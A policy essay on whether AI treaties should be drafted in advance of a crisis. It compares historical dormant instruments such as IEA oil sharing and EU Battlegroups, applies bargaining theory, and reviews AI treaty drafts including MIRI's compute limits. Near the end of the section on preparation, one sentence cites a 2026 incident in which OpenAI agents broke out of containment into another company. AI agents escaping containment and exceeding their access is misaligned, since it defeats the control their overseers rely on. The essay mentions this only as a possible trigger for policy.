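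A committee of the five permanent members' chiefs of staff began work on the terms of the special agreements in 1946. When it reported in April 1947, it had agreed on 25 of 41 articles. The Soviet Union wanted all five countries to contribute identical forces. The others preferred contributions of comparable overall value, which would have let the United States supply much of the air and sea power. The two sides also disagreed about where to station the troops and how soon to withdraw them after an operation. By 1948 the committee had given up, and no state has ever concluded a special agreement.

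When North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, the UN Security Council had no troops to call on. Two days later it recommended that members help South Korea, and on 7 July it asked them to put their forces under American command. It could do this only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings and so could not veto the resolutions. In November 1956, during the Suez crisis, the General Assembly set up a peacekeeping force within days, using soldiers that governments volunteered. States were evidently willing to send troops at short notice, but they wanted to decide each time whether to do so, and Article 43 of the UN Charter would have taken some of that choice away.

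The EU's Battlegroups were much more fully prepared, since the soldiers had already trained together. From January 2007, governments aimed to keep two units of about 1,500 soldiers each on call in six-month turns, ready to start an operation within ten days of a decision to send them. They had sent none by March 2022, when they agreed to build a larger force of up to 5,000 soldiers, partly from modified Battlegroups.

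Many emergencies arose in those fifteen years. France intervened in Mali in January 2013 with its own troops. A year later the EU decided to send a force of up to 1,000 to the Central African Republic, and spent weeks asking governments for soldiers while a Battlegroup was on call.

Deployment needed a unanimous decision by EU governments and, in Germany and some other countries, a parliamentary vote. A rota set which countries would be on standby each half-year, but it did not commit them to deploy. The countries on standby also had to pay most of the cost of an operation, because the common fund covered only a small part. A government that badly wanted an operation therefore often depended on other countries' soldiers and money.

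### Sharing oil, or selling it

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an organization of oil-importing countries unrelated to the nuclear agency in Vienna, has the most elaborate dormant mechanism in this group. Its founders wrote the mechanism into a treaty in November 1974. During the oil crisis of the previous winter, industrial countries could respond together only if all of them agreed. The founders wanted the next response to start without a political decision.

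The IEA's history of its first twenty years describes how its oil-sharing system was supposed to work. Each member keeps emergency reserves, set at 90 days of net oil imports since 1980. If the group loses 7 per cent of its normal supply, or can expect to, the agency's Secretariat makes a formal finding. It can also do so for a single member that loses more than 7 per cent. The duty to share then takes effect within 24 days unless the Governing Board blocks it. Blocking it requires roughly three quarters of the member countries, holding at least 60 per cent of the votes, so the United States could not do it alone. Once the duty takes effect, countries with more oil than a formula allows them must supply those with less than their allowance.

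Members rehearsed the oil-sharing system seven times between 1976 and 1992, in tests that lasted many weeks and took up much of the oil companies' time, according to the OECD's *Partnership of International Organisations for Effective International Rulemaking*. In 1980 they also set up an arbitration centre for disputes over shared oil, with a panel of arbitrators chosen in advance. By the mid-1990s the centre had heard no cases, because nobody had ever activated the system.

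The best opportunity came in 1979, when the Iranian revolution had almost stopped Iran's exports, several members had each lost more than 7 per cent of their supply, and Sweden formally asked the agency to act. The Board instead agreed that members would cut their demand by about 2 million barrels a day, around 5 per cent of their consumption. Each country could choose its own measures, and the commitment was political, not legal. According to the agency's own history, this substantially weakened the decision. By the agency's reckoning, no member lost 7 per cent of its supply in the Gulf crisis of 1990–91.

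The activation procedure was also less automatic than it looked. The Secretariat had to estimate how much oil would have arrived without the disruption. In 1980 the agency's director said the founders had not meant the system for ordinary market fluctuations, strikes, or shortages that would soon end. The Oil & Gas Journal editorial *IEA's Weakening System* made a more basic objection. In a working market, a country that loses one supplier outbids others for oil from elsewhere, so the loss spreads across all buyers and mostly raises the price. A very costly disruption might therefore never cause a 7 per cent shortfall in any one country. The founders had been thinking of 1973, when Arab exporters cut off particular countries.

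From the 1980s members developed a looser arrangement, in which governments agree case by case to put some of their reserves on the market, where anyone can buy the oil. The OECD's *IEA emergency response reviews* describes a shift of emphasis from sharing to these coordinated releases. The agency kept the treaty mechanism, and the IEA (2011) described the flexible arrangements as a supplement to it. There have been six releases, in 1991, 2005, 2011, twice in 2022, and in 2026. Members agreed on the 2005 release four days after Hurricane Katrina struck Louisiana, and on the first one in 2022 five days after Russia invaded Ukraine. The sharing system was designed to avoid the need for a political decision, but on paper it could take 24 days to start, so the case-by-case procedure has sometimes worked faster.

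The 2026 release followed the war in the Middle East that began on 28 February and nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil had passed. At first the IEA's director spoke of a "temporary disruption", and the EU told its members that nothing yet justified a release, according to Oil & Gas 360's *IEA sees no need yet to release emergency oil reserves* (2026). On 11 March, eleven days into the war, all 32 IEA members agreed to release 400 million barrels, their largest release ever (IEA 2026).

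A rough calculation suggests that the supply loss may have reached the old 7 per cent threshold. The Oil & Gas Journal (2026) reported that Gulf producers had cut output by at least 10 million barrels a day. That is nearly 10 per cent of the agency's forecast of world demand for the year, which S&P Global (2026) later reported as 104 million barrels a day. When the Secretariat lacks detailed figures, its rules allow it to assume that members lose oil in proportion to the world's loss. A proper finding would also count replacement supplies, which could bring the loss below 7 per cent. The agency announced a stock release and did not mention sharing.

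Members decided quickly but took longer to deliver the oil. By 7 October about 325 million barrels had reached the market, and members agreed to speed up the roughly 100 million still to come, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels of oil* (2026). The total exceeds 400 million because some countries released more than they had promised. A few days earlier, the G7 had announced a release of 100 million barrels after President Trump warned that the United States might ban diesel exports. JPMorgan's analysts, quoted in Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (2026), thought the G7 release was mostly oil that governments had already pledged in March.

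The sharing system was meant to prevent behaviour like Trump's warning. Its founders wanted to stop members from protecting themselves at one another's expense, and a stock release leaves each government free to do so. Members got a faster and more usable instrument by giving up, in practice, their most demanding obligation. The agency called the release a welcome buffer, but said in an update a few days later that reopening the strait mattered more (IEA, 2026).

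### How Kigali came about without a crisis

No disaster preceded the Kigali Amendment, which governments adopted in October 2016. In 2009, Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding hydrofluorocarbons to the Montreal Protocol, and the United States, Canada and Mexico submitted a rival text, the American-led draft that Wilkinson and colleagues cite. Several governments, including India and some Gulf states, resisted formal negotiations until 2015.

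Circumstances changed gradually over those seven years. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in June 2013 to work together on these gases. Chemical companies brought substitutes to market. India, which had been one of the main opponents, made its own proposal in 2015. The final agreement was also rather different from the early drafts. Rich countries were to start cutting in 2019, most developing countries were to freeze their use in 2024, and a group including India, Pakistan and the Gulf states had until 2028 to do so.

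Wilkinson and colleagues say that an emergency, a scandal or a shift in political opinion can each create an opportunity to adopt a prepared draft, and Kigali fits the third. But it fits badly with their first condition for an off-the-shelf agreement, that states should align on the key obligations at the "zero draft" stage, because states aligned on Kigali's obligations last. The Montreal Protocol gave them regular meetings, a fund for developing countries and a procedure for amendments, so they could keep bargaining for years without starting again. This is a good reason to draft early, but not to expect a draft to help in a crisis.

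### What separates use from non-use?

| Instrument and occasion | What existed beforehand | Who could activate it | Time from the shock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist Financing Convention, 2001 | Adopted text; consent of four states | The Security Council for parts of it; each state by ratifying | 17 days for those parts; 211 days to entry into force | Used |
| Comprehensive terrorism convention, 2001 | Disputed draft | The General Assembly, then each state | No agreement | Not used |
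| Temporary Protection Directive, 2015 | Binding law; consent | EU governments by qualified majority, if the Commission proposed it | No proposal | Not used |
| Temporary Protection Directive, 2022 | The same | The same | 8 days | Used |
| Financial Stability Forum, 2008–09 | Working body with a small staff; no treaty | G20 leaders | 199 days after Lehman's collapse | Expanded and renamed |
| Article 43 forces, from 1950 | Consent in principle; a committee; no agreed forces | The Security Council, once states had ratified special agreements | No agreements | Not used |
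| EU Battlegroups, 2007–22 | Trained troops; little common money | All EU governments, plus some parliaments | No deployment | Not used |
| IEA oil sharing, 1979 | Text, consent, staff and oil | The Secretariat, unless a large majority blocked it | No activation | Not used |
| IEA stock releases, 2026 | Oil, staff and a flexible procedure | Member governments, by agreement | 11 days to decide; deliveries unfinished after seven months | Used |
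| Kigali Amendment, 2016 | Competing drafts; an existing treaty, body and fund | Parties to the Montreal Protocol | No shock; seven years from the first drafts | Adopted |

How ready an instrument was does not explain whether it was used. Members did not use the oil-sharing system, although it was fully prepared and had been rehearsed. The Battlegroups had soldiers and were not used either. The Financial Stability Forum had very little in place, but leaders used it.

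The number of governments that had to agree also does not reliably predict whether an instrument was used. Battlegroups needed unanimity and were never deployed, but the oil release of March 2026 was unanimous too. The directive needed the same majority in the year it was used as in the year it was not.

Wilkinson and colleagues name four conditions behind the successful response to the 2008 crisis: all the major powers suffered similar harm, institutions already existed, people understood what had gone wrong, and somebody had the authority to act fast. They use these conditions to explain lasting reform, which differs somewhat from activating a prepared instrument, but the conditions can still be compared with the cases in the table. Institutions existed in every case, so their presence does not distinguish the successes from the failures. Governments activated the directive in 2022 even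 though the harm was very uneven, with Poland receiving far more refugees than Portugal. In 2015 the directive went unused even though people understood the war in Syria. No body in the table had more concentrated authority over activation than the IEA's Secretariat.

The division of the burden better explains which instruments were used. Those that governments used did not require any of them to give another money, soldiers or oil on terms it disliked. Under Resolution 1373 each state policed its own banks. In 2022 the refugees decided where to go. In an oil release each country sells its own reserves when prices are high. The instruments that governments passed over would mostly have forced an argument over who gives what to whom. The chiefs of staff could not agree on the size of national contributions. The directive had no formula for dividing up the people who came in 2015, and the Battlegroups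 left most of the costs to the countries on call. The oil-sharing system did have an agreed formula, so settling the division in advance may not be enough if the countries that lose out still dislike the result in a crisis. The draft terrorism convention failed over an unresolved definition rather than the division of a burden, but negotiators had left that question for later too.

In nearly every case where a prepared instrument went unused, governments also had an easier option, such as forming a coalition of volunteers, relocating a limited number of asylum seekers, or selling some oil. Improvised measures like these usually demand less of governments than prepared instruments do. Making a prepared text more thorough does not necessarily make governments more likely to use it, and may make them less likely to.

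This pattern counts against one piece of advice in the Chatham House paper. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that drafters can move faster by deferring enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty to a later approval stage. The drafters of Article 43 did this, and the later stage never came. An AI treaty drafted this way might oblige states to halt dangerous training runs without settling whose data centres would stop first, leaving governments to argue about that during the emergency. Insisting on an answer now, however, could mean having no text at all. Deferral is probably fine for a treaty that places few demands on states, but enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty would be the main substance of a treaty that mostly restrained American and Chinese companies.

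This explanation was devised after the fact from ten cases. Nearly every instrument has a dispute over burdens somewhere in its history, so anyone who knows that one went unused can find a dispute to blame. A stronger test would be to predict from the design alone which dormant powers governments will use next, and then compare the predictions with what happens.

### The drafts that nobody can count

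The table is small, but its bias toward prepared texts that governments adopted is a worse problem. The cases had to come from somebody's memory, and people think of the ones that left a trace. Texts that governments ignored are harder to find because they stay in ministry files, while historians record the ones that were adopted.

Nobody knows how often governments use prepared instruments when a crisis comes, because nobody knows even roughly how many unused drafts left no record. Suppose researchers can name eight instruments that were ready for a crisis that came, and governments used five of them, or about 60 per cent. If another forty drafts went unused in the same period and left no record, the true figure is five out of 48, or roughly 10 per cent.

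Wilkinson and colleagues write that prepared agreements "sit patiently in government offices worldwide", to reassure readers that the method is normal. But if there are as many as they suggest, the short list of known successes is rather discouraging.

The failures in the table are not a fair sample either. They are famous because governments had already adopted a charter, trained soldiers or filled tanks with oil. Drafts that no government had adopted are what people usually mean by an off-the-shelf treaty, but they are the hardest to find. The table has only two: the comprehensive terrorism convention, which governments did not adopt despite a shock, and the Kigali Amendment, which they adopted without one. Outside the table, the guidelines behind the 1986 conventions come closest to a success, but an international agency had already published them as official guidance.

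An unused instrument is not necessarily a failure. A few go unused because the crisis they were prepared for never happened, and a fair count would leave those out. Others may do good without being activated. The IEA's history suggests that its members' readiness to share oil may have deterred exporters, though it says nobody can verify this. Parts of an unused system can also be useful, as the reserves built up for oil sharing were when members began selling them.

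The results also depend on when the count is made. In 2021, the Temporary Protection Directive would have counted as a failure, because it had gone unused for twenty years and its own sponsor wanted to abolish it. It was first used in 2022. Some of the drafts that are unused today may also be used in a later crisis.

Researchers could do better by starting from a complete list of drafts instead of from memory. The UN's treaty records include conventions that states adopted but never brought into force. Its International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, publishes every set of draft articles it finishes, whether or not governments take any interest. The Commission's draft statute for an international criminal court, finished in 1994, became the starting point for the treaty that governments adopted four years later. The Commission also finished articles on protecting people in disasters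 in 2016, but the General Assembly decided only in December 2024 to negotiate a treaty on the subject. Researchers could go through such a list in a few months, noting for each draft whether a relevant crisis came and what governments then did. This would give the first real estimate of how often preparing a draft in advance works. It would still leave out drafts in ministry files and think-tank treaties that no government ever backed, and most AI drafts are of the second kind.

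## Why would states agree in advance to what they refuse today?

There is a simple argument that governments will never back an AI treaty prepared in advance. The United States and China refuse binding limits today, and a conditional treaty would impose the same limits later, perhaps just when the advantage they are competing for is within reach. A government that foresees this should refuse the conditional treaty for the same reason it refuses an ordinary one.

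The argument is strongest against conditional treaties and new dormant mechanisms, which states must consent to now. An off-the-shelf text only needs somebody to write it. But if governments don't help write it, they will still have to argue about who gives up what, and such disputes stopped several of the prepared instruments described in the previous section.

### Why a later duty might be easier to accept

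A state gives up less by accepting a duty that may never apply than one that applies today. In a 2024 TIME article, the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a treaty under which members would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. It argued that all existing AI was far from that point, so the treaty would not affect current systems. The politicians who sign such a treaty might also have left office before the duty begins.

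Some of the burden can't be postponed, however. Government testers can only tell that a system is near the threshold if they have been testing systems below it, so inspections would have to start long before any halt. If those inspections involved model weights, the Chinese objection that Wilkinson and colleagues describe would arise as soon as the treaty took effect.

Governments may also find it easier to agree while they don't know who will gain. *The politics of international regime formation*, by the political scientist Oran Young, examines why states manage to build institutions for some cross-border problems and not for others. His *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) uses the term "veil of uncertainty" for whatever makes it hard to predict how an institution will affect one's interests over time.

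Young took the idea from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, who used it to explain how people with opposed interests could agree on a constitution. They imagined a dairy farmer who opposes a cut in milk price supports but might accept a general rule against political interference in any price, because the farmer can't easily tell whether he would gain or lose from it. The more general and lasting a rule is, the harder it is for people to predict how it will affect them, and the more they prefer rules they could accept whatever their position turned out to be. Brennan and Buchanan assume only that people can't predict their futures well, whereas John Rawls's better-known "veil of ignorance" asks people to imagine not knowing who they are.

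No government knows whose AI system will cause the first disaster or where the damage will occur, so rules on reporting, assistance and compensation should be easier to agree on before a disaster than after one. After Chernobyl, everybody knew which country would have to pay, and the Soviet Union refused to discuss compensation.

There is much less uncertainty about who would be affected by a limit on training, since everyone can see that it would mostly bind American and Chinese companies. Neither government knows which country would be ahead when a halt came, so both might accept one as insurance against losing the race. But this works only if both feel unsure. If each expects to be ahead by then, each will see a halt as giving up a win.

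The third reason for optimism is that officials can draft agreements without committing their leaders. Soviet experts helped write the nuclear notification guidelines in 1984, when their government had accepted no general duty to warn anyone. Officials can work on such a draft safely because their leaders can disown it. But this also means that officials mostly settle points their leaders don't care much about. The chiefs of staff who planned the UN's promised army, for example, agreed on most of the text but not on the size of each country's contribution.

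### Why the bargaining might be just as hard

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives the best-known reason for pessimism. It shows that expecting to deal with each other for a long time can stop states from reaching an agreement. If a treaty will last for decades, slightly better terms are worth a great deal, so each side has more reason to hold out for them. Earlier theorists had argued that a long relationship makes cooperation easier, because cheating today invites retaliation tomorrow. Fearon accepted that this helps states to keep an agreement once they have reached one.

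In Fearon's model, two states must choose between two deals. Both would rather have either deal than none, but they disagree about which is better, and each waits for the other to give in. A deal worth z units a year to the first state is worth 1 − z to the second. The first state wants deal x and the second wants deal y, where x is the larger number. If they don't settle at once, the average wait in years is

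T = (x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly losses without an agreement, and r is the yearly rate at which governments discount the future. The wait grows without limit as r falls towards zero, meaning that governments care almost as much about later years as about this one.

In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and r is 10 per cent, which gives an average wait of one year. If the costs of having no agreement are 0.5 each, the same formula gives ten years, and if they are 50 each, about five weeks. (The last two cases are illustrations that do not come from the article.) Kingdon and Birkland explain crisis windows by attention and politics, whereas in this model a crisis speeds up agreement simply by raising the costs of each month without one.

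Until the trigger occurs, a government loses almost nothing by going without a conditional treaty, apart from the risk that the crisis comes first. So governments can easily promise to join one, but they are in no hurry to settle its terms.

Brennan and Buchanan thought lasting rules were easier to agree on, while Fearon thinks lasting terms can be harder. I think both can be right, and the formula shows how.

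If a government can't tell which of two deals favours it, the difference in their value to it (x − y) is in effect close to zero, so it has little reason to hold out for either. Governments would probably find it hard to tell which version of a rule on reporting incidents favours them, and much easier to tell with a limit on training.

Fearon acknowledges the limits of his model, which allows only two possible deals. When many compromises are possible, it is unclear from bargaining theory whether states that expect a longer future will wait longer to agree. He gives historical examples but does not test the model systematically.

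The most telling example is a June 1955 memo by John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state. Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the bargaining power this gave the United States should not be "cheaply relinquished". The arms race was expensive for both countries, but Dulles thought it was worth continuing to get better terms. An American official who expects the United States to extend its lead over China in AI could make the same argument, and so could a Chinese official who expects China to catch up.

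Fearon's argument also suggests that an AI treaty would be easier to agree on if its duties were temporary. States are fairly quick to agree on short-lived arrangements, such as joint intervention to support a currency. A draft whose duties lapse a year after the trigger unless members renew them should therefore meet less resistance than a permanent one, provided governments believe the duties would lapse.

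The threat of exclusion can also persuade reluctant states to agree. When talks on the Single European Act stalled over British objections, France and Germany raised the prospect of going ahead without Britain. A similar threat could work on most countries in an AI negotiation, but not on the United States or China, because a limit on training would achieve little without them.

Deadlines produce agreement only if negotiators believe they will hold. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the key concessions came in May 1967, shortly before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let several deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. The window for agreement after an AI crisis could act as a deadline if governments expect it to close.

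A draft may help even if nobody has signed it. When states could accept many different deals, they often settle on one that stands out, and Fearon notes that repeated negotiation within an institution creates precedents that make some deals stand out. A text that officials from several countries already know could become the obvious place to start.

### Would the promise hold when the trigger came?

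Fearon's model also shows when states would keep an agreement they had signed. They need to care about the future, detect cheating quickly, gain little from cheating before they are caught, and lose a lot if cooperation collapses. Lopsided deals are the hardest to sustain, because the state with the worse terms has the most reason to leave. When states expect that no deal would hold, they either don't negotiate seriously or sign something vague.

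Nuclear arms control shows how much detection matters. The Soviet Union rejected the on-site inspections that American senators demanded for a complete test ban. Nikita Khrushchev told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that inspectors would spy as surely as a mouse goes for cheese. In 1963 the two sides instead agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, which each could easily detect for itself. They bargained seriously over missile numbers only after reconnaissance satellites allowed each side to watch the other. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show what is running inside it.

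An AI trigger could make cheating especially tempting. The capability that alarms the testers may also be the one a government most wants, so the gain from secretly carrying on would be largest just as the duty to stop took effect. Retaliation might not deter cheating either. Fearon points out that the threat to stop cooperating loses its force when cheating shifts the balance of power. A leader who thinks the first country to build a vastly superior AI would be beyond punishment won't worry much about a rival resuming its own training.

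The balance of power may also shift between the signing of a treaty and the crisis that triggers it. A state that was behind when it signed and is now ahead will want new terms, and can threaten to leave if it doesn't get them. Some institutions schedule regular renegotiation for this reason. Signing in advance still constrains governments somewhat, because one that abandons a treaty has to explain itself in public. But governments can quietly choose weaker measures instead, as members of the International Energy Agency did in 1979.

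An advance treaty is therefore most likely to hold if it requires roughly what its members would want after the shock anyway, and it would mainly save them time.

### What would six months be worth?

A small calculation shows when that time is worth preparing for. The numbers are invented, and a "unit" is an arbitrary measure of harm.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a crisis that makes governments willing to adopt an AI treaty. Suppose also that a prepared text would bring the treaty into effect six months sooner, and that each month of delay causes 0.5 units of harm. Preparing the text would then prevent 0.2 × 6 × 0.5 = 0.6 units of harm on average. Subtracting 0.1 units for the burden of drafting leaves a net benefit of 0.5 units.

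Preparing might also make governments less likely to adopt a treaty before a crisis. If such a treaty would be worth 20 units, each percentage point off its chance of adoption lowers the expected value by 0.2 units. Preparation therefore does net harm if it lowers that chance by more than 2.5 percentage points, because the loss then exceeds preparation's expected benefit of 0.5 units (0.5 / 20 = 0.025).

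| Change from the first case | Net value of preparing (units) | Fall in the chance of an early treaty that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2.5 points |
| 5 per cent chance of a crisis | 0.05 | 0.25 points |
| 50 per cent chance of a crisis | 1.4 | 7 points |
| One month saved | 0 | None needed |
| Harm of 5 units a month | 5.9 | 29.5 points |
| Governments use the text in 60 per cent of crises | 0.26 | 1.3 points |
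| Governments use the text in 10 per cent of crises | −0.04 | None needed |
| Early treaty worth 100 units | 0.5 | 0.5 points |

The first case makes two assumptions that favour preparation. One is that governments always use the text when a crisis comes. The table also shows what happens if they use it 60 or 10 per cent of the time, the two rates from the previous section's imaginary count of forgotten drafts. At 10 per cent, preparation produces a net loss, even though it requires little. It breaks even when governments use the text in one crisis out of six. The other assumption is that drafting early saves six months, which is a lot, since drafting took up only a small part of the five months in 1986.

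The calculation leaves out the quality of the rules. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that a crisis would probably produce some rules even without preparation, but that these might be badly designed. If a prepared treaty were better by 2 units over its lifetime, that would add 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 units, almost as much as the time saved. If governments adopted a bad draft because it was available, that would reduce the total in the same way.

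The harm preparation can do by making an early treaty less likely is limited by how likely that treaty was to begin with. If the chance is only 2 per cent, eliminating it would mean a loss of 0.4 units, and preparing is still worthwhile in the first case. If the chance is 30 per cent, losing a twelfth of it cancels the benefit. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about preparation, because one thinks an early treaty is nearly impossible and the other thinks it is achievable.

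### Does preparing for a crisis excuse delay?

The main objection to preparation is that it gives governments a respectable reason to do nothing now. A minister who has funded a draft or signed a conditional treaty can say the problem is being dealt with. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, so the 2.5 points in the example can't be compared with a measured figure.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wrote on 23 September 2026 that governments should ban superintelligence "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, published the same month, Miotti defines superintelligence as swarms of autonomous AI systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. Miotti argues that slowing down does nothing about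 the danger, and that countries should ban superintelligence at home, make bilateral agreements with others, and use the West's hold over advanced chips to verify those agreements. Miotti does not want a global regulator.

Political support for a ban had grown by then. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain. The British bill, which the MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September, would also require the government to champion an international ban. Lord Hunt, a British peer, had already argued for an international moratorium that February. His *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* cites a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. This promise is also conditional, but on other people's consent rather than on a disaster.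 It is easy to make if one doubts that the others will agree, but it does suggest that there is some chance of an early treaty.

The best reply to Miotti is that governments can adopt a prepared text now if they are willing, or later if they aren't. ControlAI's own campaign illustrates this. By September it had spent months showing a draft bill to congressional offices. Then Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that the people building superintelligence thought it could kill everyone. Within three days, according to Miotti, more than 70 British parliamentarians had called on the prime minister to adopt ControlAI's UK bill. They could do this so quickly because the bill already existed. Miotti calls the outcry "a prime opportunity", which is much the same reasoning that leads others to prepare for a crisis. Support from 70 parliamentarians is still far from enough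 to pass a law, and further from securing a treaty with China.

This reply works better for an off-the-shelf text than for a conditional treaty. A government can sign an ordinary draft at any time, but a conditional treaty makes the delay part of the law by allowing training to continue until the trigger. The Existential Risk Observatory presented this as an advantage because its treaty would not obstruct AI development unnecessarily. Someone who wants development to stop now could reasonably see it as a defeat, although the same TIME article named Miotti among those thinking in similar directions. Drafters could make a conditional treaty more like an ordinary draft by letting members vote to start the duties before the trigger.

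Governments that are reluctant today would want weaker duties than they might accept after a disaster, so a treaty text softened to win their signatures now may be too weak when the crisis comes. Putting the stronger duties in a separate protocol would help, but it would mean negotiating another document.

Some people don't want the early treaty at all. In June, Persuasion published Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. A reply in the same magazine a month later, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, argues that a ban could block tools for developing vaccines or coping with climate change, and prefers government standards and testing. For a reader who agrees, an early ban has a negative value in the example, so if preparation makes one less likely, that counts in favour of preparing. Such a reader also has reason to prepare an alternative, because a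 ban might otherwise be the only proposal ready after a frightening accident.

### What if the first severe crisis comes too late?

A prepared treaty is useless if no government is in a position to adopt it. Miotti's June article describes the window for action as narrow and closing. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports a warning from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. These are judgements by worried people, and others in the field reject them. But whenever the first severe crisis comes, if it is an AI system that nobody can stop, a treaty that takes effect six months sooner will not help.

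Less extreme disasters raise a milder version of the problem. The 1986 conventions could help in later accidents, but they did nothing for the people already exposed to fallout from Chernobyl.

In the worked example, suppose that only half of the possible crises leave time for a treaty to help. The value of preparing then falls from 0.5 units to 0.2, and lowering the chance of an early treaty by one percentage point is now enough to cancel it. If the other half of the crises would be irreversible, preventing them is presumably worth far more than 20 units. If it is worth 1,000 units, lowering the chance by 0.02 percentage points cancels the value of preparing. Anyone who expects the first severe crisis to be the last should therefore put nearly all their effort into an early agreement and worry about even slight distractions from it. The example doesn't show that preparation is such a distraction.

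A conditional treaty partly answers the objection, because its trigger can be a test result rather than a disaster. The TIME article made this point in 2024, arguing that a single breakthrough might bring human-level AI within a few months of training, so the framework has to exist beforehand. But unlike other forms of preparation, a conditional treaty needs consent now, from the two governments least willing to give it.

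States don't have to agree in advance to a treaty text that is drafted and kept ready, but they will adopt it only if something frightens them while they can still act. Possible triggers include Coxon's resignation and the summer 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of containment and into another company.

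## Which AI treaty drafts exist, and how ready are they?

Researchers and campaigners have proposed at least seven AI treaties since 2023. They range from a short list of provisions to fifteen articles with a commentary, and no government appears to have negotiated any of them. The draft closest to ready for diplomatic negotiation comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to prevent the development of superhuman AI.

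Wilkinson and colleagues give a rough standard for judging draft treaties. They recommend modular agreements that governments can deploy rapidly in a crisis, with red lines on unacceptable AI risks that states have settled beforehand. They also favour working through existing institutions. In practice this probably means a fixed core, covering matters such as who meets and who decides, with separate modules for different emergencies. After an AI failure in the financial markets, for example, governments could adopt the module on finance and postpone the one on AI training. Existing bodies such as customs services and financial regulators would probably do much of the enforcing.

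### A conditional treaty in outline

The Existential Risk Observatory's Conditional AI Safety Treaty began as a few paragraphs in the 2024 TIME article. In that version, national AI safety institutes would decide when the halt should begin. A company could keep developing a general-purpose system if it showed a regulator that the yearly risk of losing control was below a threshold such as 0.002 per cent, which the article gives as the accepted level for nuclear reactors. There is no agreed way to calculate this risk for an AI system.

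*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists provisions for such a treaty. The treaty would set a compute threshold, and developers of any model above it would have to accept audits. Safety institutes or other public bodies would test the model during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and risk management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing they use. States would monitor one another by tracking chip sales through customs and financial records, using power consumption to find data centres, and inspecting sites. Ideally, these provisions would apply to military models as well as civilian ones.

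The condition for a halt changed between the article and the paper. In the article, all potentially unsafe training halts when AI in general nears the danger point. In the paper, audits start as soon as the treaty takes effect, and a pause applies only to a model that an institute has found unacceptably risky. Under the paper's version, states would therefore accept more duties on the first day in exchange for a narrower halt later.

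Anyone drafting treaty articles from the paper's list of recommendations would find gaps. The abstract gives the network of institutes authority to pause development, but the recommendations make states responsible for making a pause happen. The burden of proof is also unclear. Institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause begins only if they determine that it does. Neither condition is met if an institute is unsure, which may be the usual case.

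The institutes would also have to trust one another. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the United States would in effect rely on a Chinese institute to judge Chinese models. The TIME article listed China among the countries with such an institute. According to the paper, China had no official one, but researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work.

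The list gives no figure for the compute threshold, which the institutes would choose and revise. It also doesn't cover voting, ratification or withdrawal. Scholefield and colleagues think governments could already adopt parts of it without a treaty, by requiring reports from cloud companies and security audits within their own borders.

### Fifteen articles from MIRI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, with notes on the reasons for each article and the older treaties it draws on. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. States that join would not build superintelligence or let anyone build it on their territory, and would assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop it elsewhere.

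Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, so the working rules are based on amounts of computation and hardware. The drafts measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps, and compare groups of chips with the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI agreement |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
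| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Holding chips equal to more than 16 H100s | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

A group that stayed under the chip limit could break the training ban only very slowly. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The ban is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, used about three times the permitted amount, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025.

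States would have 120 days to find every larger cluster and move it into a declared facility. After that, they would update their chip register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Chip factories that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. States would also restrict research, because better algorithms could make up for smaller training runs. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the restricted research includes work on more efficient AI chips and on methods that would drastically reduce the computing needed to build a very capable general-purpose system.

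A new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate inspections, keep the list of approved techniques and propose changes to the limits. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would oversee it. The council would act only by consensus and each member could veto what the technical body does, so the two governments would have complete control over this central body. They would also keep using their own intelligence agencies to monitor compliance.

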